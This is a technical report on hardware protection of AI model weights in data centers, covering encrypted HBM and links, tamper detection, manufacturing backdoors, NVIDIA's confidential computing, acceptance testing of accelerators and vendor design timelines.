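Wang and colleagues simulated language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters on an accelerator that encrypts its memory and works with a processor that encrypts its own. Protection increased the time to the first token by 48% to 73% and the time to generate the rest by 40% to 45%. The delay arises because the two sides encrypt data in pieces of different sizes, so they have to exchange counters and tags and re-encrypt data as it passes between them. The figures therefore do not measure how much encrypting HBM slows an accelerator. An accelerator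 that keeps its weights in HBM for weeks and exchanges only short queries and answers with the host should slow down far less, though a vendor would have to simulate its own chip to know how much.

### Why integrity matters even without a probe

Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some chip designers encrypt memory without an integrity check because integrity protection is expensive, though security experts generally regard this as a risk.

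RowHammer is one reason to pay for encryption of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It is a fault in which repeatedly reading some rows of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows, so an attacker needs only ordinary memory accesses. Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) produced such bit flips in a real HBM2 chip in *An Experimental Analysis of RowHammer in HBM2 DRAM Chips*. The error rate differed by up to 79% between parts of the stack, and the chip contained an undisclosed defence that ran during refresh operations. HBM2 is several generations old, so a buyer should ask for test results on the memory in the product being sold.

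RowHammer could compromise the firewall itself if the table that records which pages the host may read sits in HBM, because a single flipped bit could open a page of weights. Encryption alone does not reliably prevent this, since in counter mode, flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. Keeping the table on the chip avoids the problem if the table is small enough to fit. A larger table in HBM needs an integrity tag that the firewall checks before using an entry.

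### Encrypted links between accelerators

The cables and circuit boards that connect accelerators are much easier to reach than the wires to HBM. Control SC-8(1) therefore requires accelerators in a Weight Enclave to encrypt the traffic between them in hardware and to detect changes to it.

Thiergart and colleagues require both link encryption and an encrypted path from the owner to the accelerator. Link encryption does not replace the encrypted path, because the host at the end of an encrypted link could still read data that the accelerator sent in a form the host can decrypt.

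Encrypting links takes fewer resources than encrypting memory. An accelerator whose links carry 900 GB/s in each direction needs about 28 of the engines described above for outgoing traffic and about 28 more for incoming traffic. Messages also arrive in order, so each side can count them, whereas memory needs stored counters because the accelerator may return to any address at any time.

Some switches that connect accelerators add up their results as the data passes through, which speeds up training, but they need plaintext to do the addition. The owner would have to either include the switch in the trusted computing base, with its own attestation and tamper protection, or turn the function off.

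### Detecting an intruder and erasing the weights

Tamper detection is meant to catch a physical attack early enough to destroy the data the attacker wants. A sensor might react to light inside a sealed case, an unusual voltage, or a break in a fine mesh of wires over the chip. Under SR-9, the response may include zeroization, or erasing the sensitive data.

*Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chips from reverse engineering, describes weaknesses in tamper detection and memory erasure. Smart cards and similar chips may have a shield over the front, but an attacker can go in through the silicon at the back. Erased memory can also keep a physical trace of its contents, and the erasure fails if that trace lasts long enough for an attacker to read it.

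Overwriting HBM is quick, but the accelerator needs power to do it. An attacker could prevent this by cutting the power first, and cooling the memory makes its contents decay more slowly. If the HBM is encrypted, the chip only has to destroy the key. That takes very little energy, so a small backup supply could do this after the power fails.

False alarms limit how sensitive the sensors can be. If each accelerator raised one false alarm every ten years, a site with 10,000 accelerators would have nearly three a day. This may be acceptable for inference, because reloading an accelerator takes a few minutes at most. A training run that uses all 10,000 could lose work each time, so its operator might prefer to raise an alarm first and erase only if a second sensor is also triggered.

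Some attackers infer secrets without opening the hardware, by measuring its power use or electromagnetic emissions. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, concludes that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these side-channel attacks, and that independent researchers struggle to study it because the designs are proprietary. The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks around systems in the Weight Enclave, which should stop a receiver in the next room but would not stop a listening device inside the package, as in Di Natale and colleagues' experiment. Engineers who add encryption engines should therefore ensure that the engines' power use does not reveal the key.

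### Backdoors added during manufacture

All of these protections depend on the factory having built the chip as designed. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. For instance, a few added circuits could make the firewall allow any read after the host sends a secret number. Attestation would not reveal the backdoor, because the report covers firmware and settings, and both would be correct.

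Control SR-5(2) requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. The tests check that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation produces valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They should catch mistakes and crude counterfeits, but they are unlikely to catch a well-hidden backdoor. If a 64-bit number triggers the backdoor, a tester trying a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

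SR-10 adds physical inspection, including X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. The chance of finding tampering depends on where the attacker intervened. A change to the masks, the patterns used to print the chip, appears in every chip made from them. One sample could reveal it if the inspector can compare the chip with the original design and find a few extra circuits among more than 100 billion transistors. An attacker who swaps individual chips during shipping leaves almost all of the delivery intact. If 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 were swapped, a random sample of 100 would miss all 10 about 90% of the time.

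A buyer cannot do much of this work alone, since only the vendor has the design files and access to the factory. SR-9(1) therefore calls for chip providers to use anti-tamper techniques throughout design, manufacturing and integration. The US government's Trusted Foundry program vets manufacturers, but only government contractors can use it. Other buyers can still limit the damage from a backdoor in the firewall. The backdoor would expose the weights to the host, but the attacker would still have to get them out of the Weight Enclave, and separate hardware caps the speed of its outbound traffic.

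## Judging and testing an accelerator against the specification

A buyer can compare an accelerator with the specification on paper before testing any hardware. The table covers seven product families. The NVIDIA columns describe confidential-computing mode, which the operator has to switch on. The Huawei column describes GuardAIn, the research prototype on the Ascend 910A. "Not checked" means that a buyer still has to look for the answer in the vendor's technical documents. The vendor may have the feature and document it.

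| Requirement | NVIDIA Hopper | NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA Rubin | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | AWS Trainium | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host access blocked | Yes | Yes | Claimed | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes (prototype) |
| Rules controlled by the device | Partly, needs a processor TEE | Partly, needs a processor TEE | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Yes (prototype) |
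| Own root of trust | Yes | Yes | Claimed | Planned for future GPUs | Not checked | Not checked | Yes (prototype) |
| Code authentication | Firmware; kernels rely on the processor TEE | Firmware; kernels rely on the processor TEE | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Kernels and their order (prototype) |
| Encrypted links | To the host only | To the host and between GPUs | Claimed for a whole rack | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | To the host only (prototype) |
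| HBM encryption | No | Unclear | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Physical attacks in scope | Basic ones | Basic ones | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

Most of the Hopper and Blackwell entries rest on NVIDIA's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). It classifies a probe on the PCIe bus as a basic physical attack and excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks. The entry on Blackwell's HBM is unclear because the paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt GPU memory but does not explain what they cover. The older H100 protects HBM by access control alone, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same IBM and Ohio State group that scanned the H100's registers.

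The evidence for Rubin is a marketing page. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims confidential computing across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack and calls the architecture "zero-trust". That label doesn't show whether a Rubin GPU can keep the host out without relying on a processor TEE, so a buyer should ask NVIDIA.

The entry for AMD comes from Wang and colleagues, who report that AMD plans to build an open-source root of trust into future GPUs. Their survey, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, found complete attestation only on accelerators from NVIDIA, Graphcore and Huawei. Of the 44 devices in the surveyed designs, 34 had no attestation. However, the 44 include old graphics cards and simulations of Google's first and third TPU generations, so the count is weak evidence about the chips that AMD and Google sell now.

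### How NVIDIA's confidential computing works

On Hopper and Blackwell, a protected session goes through these steps.

1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. As it starts, the GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, then prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.
2. The GPU reserves most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region. It blocks direct reads and writes to this region and hides most of its control registers from the host.
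3. The hypervisor starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it. NVIDIA's driver runs inside this virtual machine and agrees on a secret key with the GPU. Both sides derive separate keys from it for commands and for data.
4. A verifier checks signed reports from the GPU and the processor.
5. The owner of the weights sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which decrypts the model and encrypts it again for the GPU.
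6. The virtual machine puts this ciphertext in a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. The GPU copies it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return the same way.
7. When the session ends, the GPU destroys its keys and erases its memory.

NVIDIA calls the staging area a bounce buffer. The host can read it, but it contains only ciphertext. Both sides keep a counter, and each message uses a new counter value, so the same data produces different ciphertext each time. If the host records a message and sends it again, the message fails its check because the receiver's counter has advanced.

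Copying everything through a buffer takes time, and Blackwell GPUs have a faster alternative that lets the GPU access a confidential virtual machine's memory directly. It combines TDISP, a protocol through which the virtual machine and a device establish trust, with IDE, which encrypts traffic on the PCIe link. The processor and the GPU must both support this, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur still described this as a future option for the B100 and B200, and release notes from NVIDIA (2025) that month listed the B200 with a bounce buffer. A buyer who needs direct access should check which processor, firmware and driver versions support it.

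To start the attestation in step 4, the verifier sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU includes in its signed report so that nobody can submit an old report. The verifier follows the certificates back to the device's identity key and checks with NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then compares the firmware measurements with NVIDIA's list of expected values. When an Intel processor and an H100 attest together, Intel's verification service can relay the GPU's evidence. Wang and colleagues warn that this may expose the accelerator's identifiers and security settings to the service, and they recommend separating the two checks.

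Protection for traffic between GPUs depends on the GPU generation. On Hopper, a mode called Protected PCIe assigns all eight GPUs in a server and their four switches to one virtual machine, but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs, which would be enough for the trillion-parameter model on six accelerators.

According to an NVIDIA operations guide (2025), confidential mode also does not support sharing one GPU among several jobs through Multi-Instance GPU, or letting network cards read GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA. The operator has to keep the driver loaded between jobs. If the driver exits, it destroys the session keys, and the GPU cannot establish new ones until a reset has erased its memory. The operator would then have to reload the whole model.

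### Why the processor TEE still matters

Thiergart and colleagues fault Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on a processor TEE. NVIDIA's white paper confirms that this TEE is necessary and must be either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. It recommends a newer version of SEV that also protects memory integrity.

The white paper and the draft standard can both be right, even though the white paper describes memory protections built into the GPU. The circuits that block outside reads are on the GPU, and NVIDIA's firmware configures them. But the GPU accepts commands from whoever holds the session keys, which is the driver in the confidential virtual machine. An intruder who takes over that virtual machine can make the GPU send back the weights and then decrypt them with those keys. The virtual machine also holds the owner's decryption key, so the intruder may not need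 the GPU.

An intruder can sometimes get into the virtual machine without attacking Intel's or AMD's hardware. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many servers, can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. The paper's design releases keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and disables the functions that would copy out the virtual machine's memory. A buyer of NVIDIA hardware who wants protection from administrators needs a measure of this kind.

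Code verification has a similar gap. The GPU rejects firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but it relies on the virtual machine to submit the right kernels. The driver even controls the flag that allows programs to run after attestation, so the owner of the weights should check the attestation reports before releasing any key rather than rely on the flag.

On paper, Blackwell does well on its root of trust and its encrypted links, but falls short on control of the rules and on code authentication. NVIDIA could close much of this gap by letting the owner exchange keys directly with the GPU, as Graphcore's ITX and GuardAIn do. It would also need a way to check kernels without relying on the host.

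### Where these designs fit among the alternatives

Wang and colleagues sort the ways of controlling access to an accelerator into six methods, according to what enforces the rules.

| What enforces the rules | What it can stop | Main weakness for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| A processor TEE that holds the workload | Host software reading the workload in host memory | The accelerator's driver remains exposed |
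| A processor TEE that also holds the driver | The same, plus tampering with the driver | A large body of trusted software on the host |
| A trusted layer in or beside the hypervisor | The ordinary operating system | Cannot stop an attacker who controls that layer |
| The processor's firmware | The operating system and hypervisor | Often has coarse or limited memory regions |
| A filter on the bus | Forbidden requests on their way to the accelerator | Sees only the traffic that crosses that bus |
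| The accelerator itself | Host software and other jobs on the accelerator | Needs changes to the accelerator |

Most designs combine several methods. Of the 34 designs for separate accelerators, the type that data centers use, 26 put controls in the accelerator, usually together with a processor TEE. The H100, one of the 26, keeps the driver in a confidential virtual machine and uses firewalls on the GPU.

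The memory firewall described in the SL5 draft would use the last method without depending on the first two. Wang and colleagues support this possibility, arguing that an accelerator does not need a processor TEE because software can manage a job without seeing its contents. For example, a driver can allocate memory for encrypted weights without being able to read them. ITX and GuardAIn already work without a processor TEE.

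TDISP is a mixed design, in which the processor and the accelerator share control. Blackwell's direct route is likely to be faster than a bounce buffer, but it does not bring the GPU closer to the draft standard, because the processor still partly controls what the GPU trusts.

### What protection costs in speed

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* claims that confidential computing runs at up to 98% of unprotected speed. The company tested Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on its HGX B300 system with an Intel processor. It ran the tests with confidential computing on and off, varying the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256.

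| Length of input and output | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens in, 1,024 out | 2.0% to 7.5% |
| 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0% to 3.6% |

Only two of the fourteen tests reached 98% of unprotected throughput. The average loss was 3.9%, so "about 96%" would be a fairer summary. The results also depend on recent changes to the AI software. One of these keeps the reading back of each token from blocking the scheduler, because confidential mode can otherwise prevent copying and computing from running at the same time. NVIDIA lists the time to the first token among its measurements but omits it from its table of results.

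Researchers outside NVIDIA measured much higher overhead. Schambach and colleagues ran Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters, on one H200 with an Intel processor, and compared its performance with that in an unprotected virtual machine. For inputs and outputs of 128 tokens, they report a throughput overhead of 62.8% with one request at a time and 35.0% with 64 at a time. The delay before the first token rose by 38.3% for an input of 32 tokens and by 11.2% for one of 1,024.

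These percentages probably measure extra time per token rather than lost throughput, so their base differs from NVIDIA's. The paper reports a 35.2% increase in the time between tokens, whereas a 35% fall in throughput would have made each token take about 54% longer. If so, the loss of throughput was about 39% with one request and 26% with 64, still several times NVIDIA's worst result. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, whose software they tested, so they have an interest in showing that the software adds no overhead of its own, but no obvious reason to make NVIDIA's confidential mode look slow.

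The two results are compatible because the tests differ in almost every respect, including GPU generation, software and model size. NVIDIA explains that much of the overhead comes from submitting work securely, which affects small units of work most. If this added half a millisecond to each step, a small model that needs 2 milliseconds per step would take 25% longer, while the trillion-parameter example, which needs about 33 milliseconds to read its weights, would take only 1.5% longer.

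A developer with a large model and many users can therefore expect a loss closer to NVIDIA's figures, but should measure it with its own model and software. Neither test covered training, which moves more data between the host and the GPU when it saves checkpoints. Encryption slows those transfers.

### Preparing an acceptance test

Under control SR-5(2) of the draft standard, buyers should test memory isolation, attestation and firmware checks on a sample of accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues also want the purchase contract to list the security features as functional requirements and to provide for this testing. Without such terms, a buyer who found a leak might have no right to return the chips.

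A buyer can test memory isolation by filling the protected memory with a fake model made of random 16-byte markers, loaded through the normal encrypted route. The buyer then tries to read that memory through every path and searches whatever comes back for the markers. Sixteen random bytes are very unlikely to match by chance, so a single match is strong evidence of a leak.

Each test needs a control run with the protection off. If the tester's tools can't find the markers in that run, failing to find them with the protection on is not evidence that the protection works. The tester should also have full control of the host, including its hypervisor and firmware, because the firewall is meant to stop an attacker who has that control.

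| Path and test | Expected refusal | What a failure looks like | What a pass cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-mapped window: read and write every address | Zeros or an error, with the weights unchanged | Markers in the data, or altered weights | That the window stays closed under settings nobody tried |
| Copy engine: order copies from protected pages | An error, or ciphertext that differs each time | Markers, or identical ciphertext from repeated copies | That every engine and command obeys the same rule |
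| Peer device: read from a network card and another accelerator | An error on every link | Markers on the other device | How the chip responds to a device built to break the protocol |
| Debug port: connect test equipment | No response, or erasure before the port opens | Readable memory or keys | That no secret unlocking command exists |
| Management controller: send every possible command code | Basic health data and permitted commands such as reset | Memory contents, or a changed security setting | That no longer sequence of commands opens a path |
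| Error and crash dumps: cause faults on protected pages | Encrypted records only | Markers in the driver's logs | What rare hardware faults record |
| Reset: interrupt a running model, then read its memory | Zeros everywhere | Markers that survive the reset | That erasure works after every kind of interruption |

NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as unsupported in confidential mode, but that could mean either that the hardware blocks reads from peer devices or only that the driver does not offer the function. A hostile host can replace the driver, so the test device should send its read requests straight to the GPU. Testers should also check the white paper's claims that confidential mode disables the standard debug port and limits the management controller to anonymous data about the card's health. Both claims are easy to test.

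A leak may last only a moment, so the tester should have a program poll the memory window continuously while the accelerator loads a model, runs it and resets. If 1,000 resets produce no leak, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 resets leak under those conditions. An attacker who can reset the machine at will could still exploit a rarer fault, so the order of operations also needs a design review.

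Performance counters need a separate check because they can help an attacker infer what a program is doing. NVIDIA turns them off in full confidential mode but leaves them on in a developer mode that uses the same encryption, so a model could run normally in the weaker mode without anyone noticing. The owner should confirm that the attestation report distinguishes the two modes, and should reject an accelerator in developer mode.

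### Testing attestation and firmware checks

A test that only confirms that a genuine accelerator produces a valid report would miss most attacks. The tester should also submit bad evidence and confirm that the weight owner's system withholds the keys. The bad evidence should include

- an old report with an outdated random number;
- a report with one altered byte;
- a genuine report from an accelerator with unapproved firmware or settings;
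- a genuine report from a different accelerator.

The last case is the attack that *TEE.fail* used against NVIDIA's attestation. The key exchange has to fail unless the accelerator that signed the report also holds the session key.

Passing all of these tests would show that the system recognises the approved firmware, but not that the firmware is safe or that the manufacturer's signing keys are still secret.

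For the firmware test, the buyer should try to install an unsigned image, an image signed with the wrong key, and a valid image with one bit changed. The chip should reject all three and either keep running its approved firmware or refuse to start. The buyer should also try to swap the image in host memory while the chip is loading it.

Old but validly signed firmware is a harder case. NVIDIA aims to stop rollback attacks, which install such firmware, and NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists returning from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as not supported. As with GPUDirect RDMA, "not supported" may not mean that the hardware blocks the downgrade, so the buyer should attempt it on a spare machine.

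The number of accelerators a buyer needs to test depends on the type of fault. A design mistake is present in every chip, so detailed tests on a few accelerators can find it. A wrong setting or outdated firmware may affect only some machines, but the buyer can check for these on every accelerator through attestation, with little effort. The buyer should therefore attest the whole delivery and use a small sample for tests that take days or might damage a chip.

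### Reviewing what tests cannot reach

Even a long series of tests covers only a tiny part of what the firewall might do, so reviewers have to examine the design itself. The 24 KiB permission table for 192 GiB of HBM has 196,608 bits, and therefore 2^196,608 possible states.

That review can usefully start with a list of every unit on the chip that can send requests to memory. For each unit, the vendor should show which circuit checks its requests, who can change the rule, and what happens during a reset. A unit without an entry may be an untested gap in the firewall.

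Outsiders can do only part of this work. The only open-source component that Gu and colleagues could study was the driver's kernel module, so they had to reconstruct much of the rest from patents, talks and experiments. They reported their security findings to NVIDIA. A large buyer can ask for the design files and firmware source under a confidentiality agreement. A smaller buyer will probably have to rely on an independent laboratory that several customers trust.

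Formal verification can cover cases that testing cannot reach, because it proves mathematically that a design has a property for every possible input. For a memory firewall, engineers could compare two copies of the design that receive identical outside requests and differ only in the contents of protected memory. If nothing visible from outside ever differs between the copies, the host cannot learn the contents through the behaviour that the proof covers. The proof needs an exception for the encrypted output that the accelerator is supposed to release.

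Such a proof is more practical for the checking circuit than for a whole accelerator, which has far more interacting parts. The proof holds only if its assumptions do, so if it assumes that every request carries the correct source label, the engineers must also verify the circuits that attach the labels. It will miss timing leaks unless the formal model includes timing, and it cannot show that the factory built the chip as designed. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe formal verification as part of the foundation for a root of trust, but do not specify which NVIDIA components have been verified this way. A buyer should ask exactly which properties the vendor proved and under what assumptions.

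Firmware needs an independent audit because it can open the firewall even when the hardware works correctly. The auditors should read the code that writes the permission table, handles resets and processes commands from the host, then attack it with malformed commands. They should also build the firmware from the source they reviewed and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation report. If the measurements differ, the accelerator may be running code they did not review.

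Wang and colleagues cite an attack in which attackers injected malicious firmware into an accelerator's microcontroller and could steal or change data that the TEE was supposed to protect. The vulnerable designs left the accelerator's driver outside the TEE. A memory firewall also deliberately leaves the driver outside, so it depends even more on the accelerator rejecting bad firmware.

### Testing again after an update

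A firmware update can introduce a fault into an accelerator that previously passed every test. NVIDIA's compatibility matrix lists a fault in Hopper firmware 1.6.0 that could make a GPU "fall off the bus", losing contact with the host, while starting in Protected PCIe mode. NVIDIA advises using version 1.7.0 for that mode. Nothing suggests that this reliability fault exposed any data. But it occurred during startup in a security mode, when the GPU is also setting up its protections, so after a firmware update a buyer should repeat the isolation tests as well as check that the machine starts.

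Because downgrades are limited, an operator who moved every Hopper server to version 1.8.0 and then found a problem could not count on returning to 1.7.1. It would be safer to update a few machines first, run the full set of tests on them with the fake model, and add the new firmware to the approved list only if the machines pass. Until then, the weight owner's system should refuse to send them real weights.

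On a Hopper or Blackwell system, the protection also depends on the processor's firmware, the software in the confidential virtual machine and NVIDIA's driver, so engineers should repeat at least part of the test when any of these changes. Automating the tests makes this practical. For example, an automated scan can check the GPU's registers before and after each update, so engineers need to examine only the locations that have changed.

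Between updates, Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation, with a log that reveals any tampering. Repeated reports can show that an accelerator has restarted with different firmware or settings since its last check. If researchers later discover a flaw in approved firmware, the reports won't reveal it. The owner then has to remove that version from the approved list, stop sending keys to the affected machines and decide whether to unload models already running on them.

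## Planning for the years the silicon takes

None of the accelerators compared above clearly meets the whole specification, so a buyer who wants a full memory firewall will probably have to persuade a vendor to build one. In control SA-4 of the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to present their requirements during the architecture and design phases, because the security features have to be in the design before it goes to the factory (tape-out). They warn that buyers cannot gain influence over a vendor's roadmap retroactively.

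### From a request to a running machine

The buyer and the vendor of a new chip first agree on what the firewall must block and write those requirements into a contract. In the architecture phase, the vendor's engineers decide which units the chip will have, how they connect, and how much area and power each may use. Logic designers then describe every unit in a hardware description language. Verification engineers test that description in simulation and on emulators, machines that imitate the future chip at a small fraction of its speed. Layout engineers turn the description into shapes that a factory can print, and the vendor sends them to the factory in a step called tape-out.

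The factory makes the masks and builds the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer. A packaging company mounts each compute chip beside its HBM. When the first chips come back, the vendor's engineers look for faults that simulation missed. Firmware can work around some of them. The others require a respin, in which the engineers correct the design and the factory builds it again.

Once the chips work, the vendor and its largest customers qualify them by running them for weeks in complete servers, under heat and heavy load. Volume production and installation follow.

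Vendors rarely publish how long each stage takes, but some overall estimates exist. In *Part II* of a series on hardware that lets AI developers prove how they use their chips, Petrie and Aarne (2025) roughly estimate that adding such hardware to all leading accelerators would take one to four years. They also cite sources who estimate that a major architectural change takes three years from design to rollout.

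The schedule below starts with a request made in October 2026. The stage lengths are rough estimates, chosen so that the totals fit those published figures.

| Stage | Optimistic case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and contract | 3 months, to January 2027 | 9 months, to July 2027 |
| Wait for a chip whose architecture is still open | None | 9 months, to April 2028 |
| Architecture | 5 months, to June 2027 | 8 months, to December 2028 |
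| Logic design, with verification alongside | 7 months, to January 2028 | 9 months, to September 2029 |
| Final verification and layout, ending in tape-out | 5 months, to June 2028 | 7 months, to April 2030 |
| Fabrication and packaging | 5 months, to November 2028 | 6 months, to October 2030 |
| Tests on first silicon | 3 months, to February 2029 | 4 months, to February 2031 |
| Respin | None | 8 months, to October 2031 |
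| Qualification | 3 months, to May 2029 | 6 months, to April 2032 |
| Volume production | 4 months, to September 2029 | 6 months, to October 2032 |
| Installation and acceptance tests | 2 months, to November 2029 | 4 months, to February 2033 |

The optimistic case assumes that the vendor is about to start designing the architecture of a suitable chip and gets the silicon right the first time. In the slow case, the vendor starts its next chip before the contract talks finish, so the firewall has to wait for the one after, which then needs a respin. The wait and the respin account for part of the difference of more than three years, and the rest comes from every other stage taking a little longer.

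The optimistic schedule meets the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 with about a month to spare, but a single six-month respin would move installation to May 2030. The Task Force allows six months for switching SL5 on. Even in the optimistic case, that is only enough time for volume production and installation, so the vendor must already have a qualified chip when the laboratory decides to make the switch.

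The main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is in a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. They note that OpenAI expected to reach full automation by 2028. In the optimistic case, the chip goes to the factory in mid-2028.

Petrie and Aarne also give a longer figure of 3.7 to 7.9 years. It includes the 2.7 to 3.9 years that an older generation of chips takes to stop being useful for frontier development, which they base on data from the research institute Epoch AI. The longer figure suits their purpose because a guarantee about a country's AI development has to cover most of its chips. A developer that only wants to protect weights can move its most valuable models to the new chips first, but it then has to keep those models off the old chips, because a thief needs only one unprotected copy.

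### Why a firewall is hard to add late

The permission table is small and the circuit that reads it is simple, but making the rest of the chip work with them is difficult.

Labels that mark each request's source add bits to every message on the on-chip network, and every unit that sends or forwards messages has to handle them. If the check sits at the memory controllers, it needs room in one of the most crowded parts of the chip and must not slow down several terabytes of traffic a second. Copy engines have to record who queued each command. Debug logic reaches into almost every unit and needs a reliable way to be shut off. Links between accelerators need encryption engines at both ends.

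The firmware has to manage the table and clear memory in the right order, while the driver has to work without the access that older drivers relied on. A late change to any of these parts means engineers have to repeat verification they had already finished.

Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud* lists similarly broad changes for confidential computing on a GPU, which affect the chip, its driver, the guest operating system and the hypervisor.

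NVIDIA's experience partly contradicts the advice to start early. Its GPUs already had a protected area of memory for video, to stop people from copying films. The hardware raised a fault if any engine read from that area and then tried to write outside it, except for a secure display engine that sent the picture to the screen. NVIDIA's engineers adapted this approach for the A100, the generation before the H100, and called the result Ampere Protected Memory. It kept data confidential, but it did not hide the code or stop an attacker from altering the code or the data. The engineers asked for the full set of features late in the H100's hardware development, and their colleagues were still able to add them.

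An outside buyer may not get the same result, because this request came from inside the company and the engineers had a working mechanism to build on. The H100 also relies on the host processor's TEE, so a firewall that has to work without that TEE would probably need more changes to the accelerator.

### What the vendor stands to gain

A vendor has to weigh the firewall against other features its engineers could add. The extra sales would come mostly from the few buyers who distrust their own hosts, but any delay it caused would affect every buyer of that chip generation. Confidential computing already lets the vendor sell to banks and hospitals, which may not ask for anything stricter.

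Petrie and Aarne guess that data center operators might accept a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% if the project has high-level support. The added silicon should stay within the 1% to 2% range, since the research prototypes needed very little extra hardware. Lost speed may matter more, because NVIDIA measured an average loss of 3.9% in its own tests. An operator would have to buy about 4% more accelerators to get the same output, which is above the range Petrie and Aarne think operators would typically accept.

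AI laboratories could change this by asking for the firewall together, but their incentives are weak too. Nevo gives two reasons in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A laboratory bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind if its rivals do not. A shared requirement would help with the second problem because every laboratory would have the same expense.

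Buyers also have few suppliers to choose from. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most HBM, and *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) forecast that NVIDIA would account for the largest share of demand in 2027. The equipment used to make HBM can come from even fewer suppliers. Until the autumn of 2024, SK Hynix bought all its machines for bonding memory layers from one company, Hanmi. After SK Hynix ordered some from a competitor, Hanmi withdrew its service staff from SK Hynix's factories in April 2025, and SK Hynix placed a new order to get them back.

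A vendor that depends on such a supply chain has good reason to avoid unnecessary changes, especially for a single customer. Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers for critical parts where feasible, and other safeguards where there are too few to choose from.

Common standards would make the request easier to grant, since a vendor could design one firewall for all its customers. They would also help laboratories that run models on several families of chip and would otherwise need separate software to verify each one. IAPS called for a security standard specific to AI data centers, developed in phases, and noted that none existed. The SL5 draft has since given vendors a common goal, but they still need a common format for reporting the firewall's settings and a shared set of tests.

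### NVIDIA's confidential computing, from 2022 to 2025

The schedule above is based on estimates, so it helps to compare it with features that vendors have delivered. NVIDIA announced the H100 in March 2022 and presented confidential computing as one of its features.

| Date | What customers could use | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Early access on the H100 | 16 |
| February 2024 | General release, one GPU per virtual machine | 23 |
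| September 2024 | General availability on Microsoft's Azure cloud | 30 |
| April 2025 | Eight Hopper GPUs in one virtual machine | 37 |
| August 2025 | General availability on the B200, one GPU per virtual machine | 41, counted from the H100 |

The early-access version of the white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) is dated July 25, 2023. NVIDIA formally released the feature in February 2024, according to its release notes (NVIDIA, 2024), but did not announce general access until April 25. The August 2025 entry is the date of the release notes that list the B200, so customers may have had the feature on that chip slightly earlier.

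The whole job took longer than the 23 months between announcement and general release, because NVIDIA had designed the silicon before it announced the chip. The company seems to have spent much of those 23 months on software and testing. Its engineers said in 2023 that general release would have to wait for performance work and enough time for security testing.

The general release was also far from ready for a frontier model. It allowed only one GPU per virtual machine, did not support debugging, and could not replace its encryption keys without restarting the virtual machine. Hande (2024) announced the Azure service in *General Availability* on September 24, 2024, and recommended it for inference and for tuning or training small to medium-sized models, such as the speech recogniser Whisper.

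Operators who split a model across six accelerators had to wait for the eight-GPU mode, which NVIDIA introduced in an announcement dated April 23, 2025. NVIDIA left NVLink encryption out of that mode to improve performance. Blackwell can encrypt those links, but in its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200 and called the limit temporary. A buyer who read the 2022 announcement would therefore have waited at least 41 months for encrypted links between B200s.

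### The standard for trusted device assignment

TDISP, the PCIe protocol that lets a confidential virtual machine work directly with a device, has taken longer. Solomon (January 17, 2023) wrote in *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* that PCI-SIG, the industry group behind PCIe, had recently introduced the protocol after almost two years of development, which puts the start of the work in early 2021.

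The protocol was probably public by September 2022. Wu (2022) had presented it at a conference that year in *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment*, and Intel (2022) published a software guide for this kind of trusted device access in September. In August 2025, 35 months later, NVIDIA was selling B200s but still described direct access as a future option for them.

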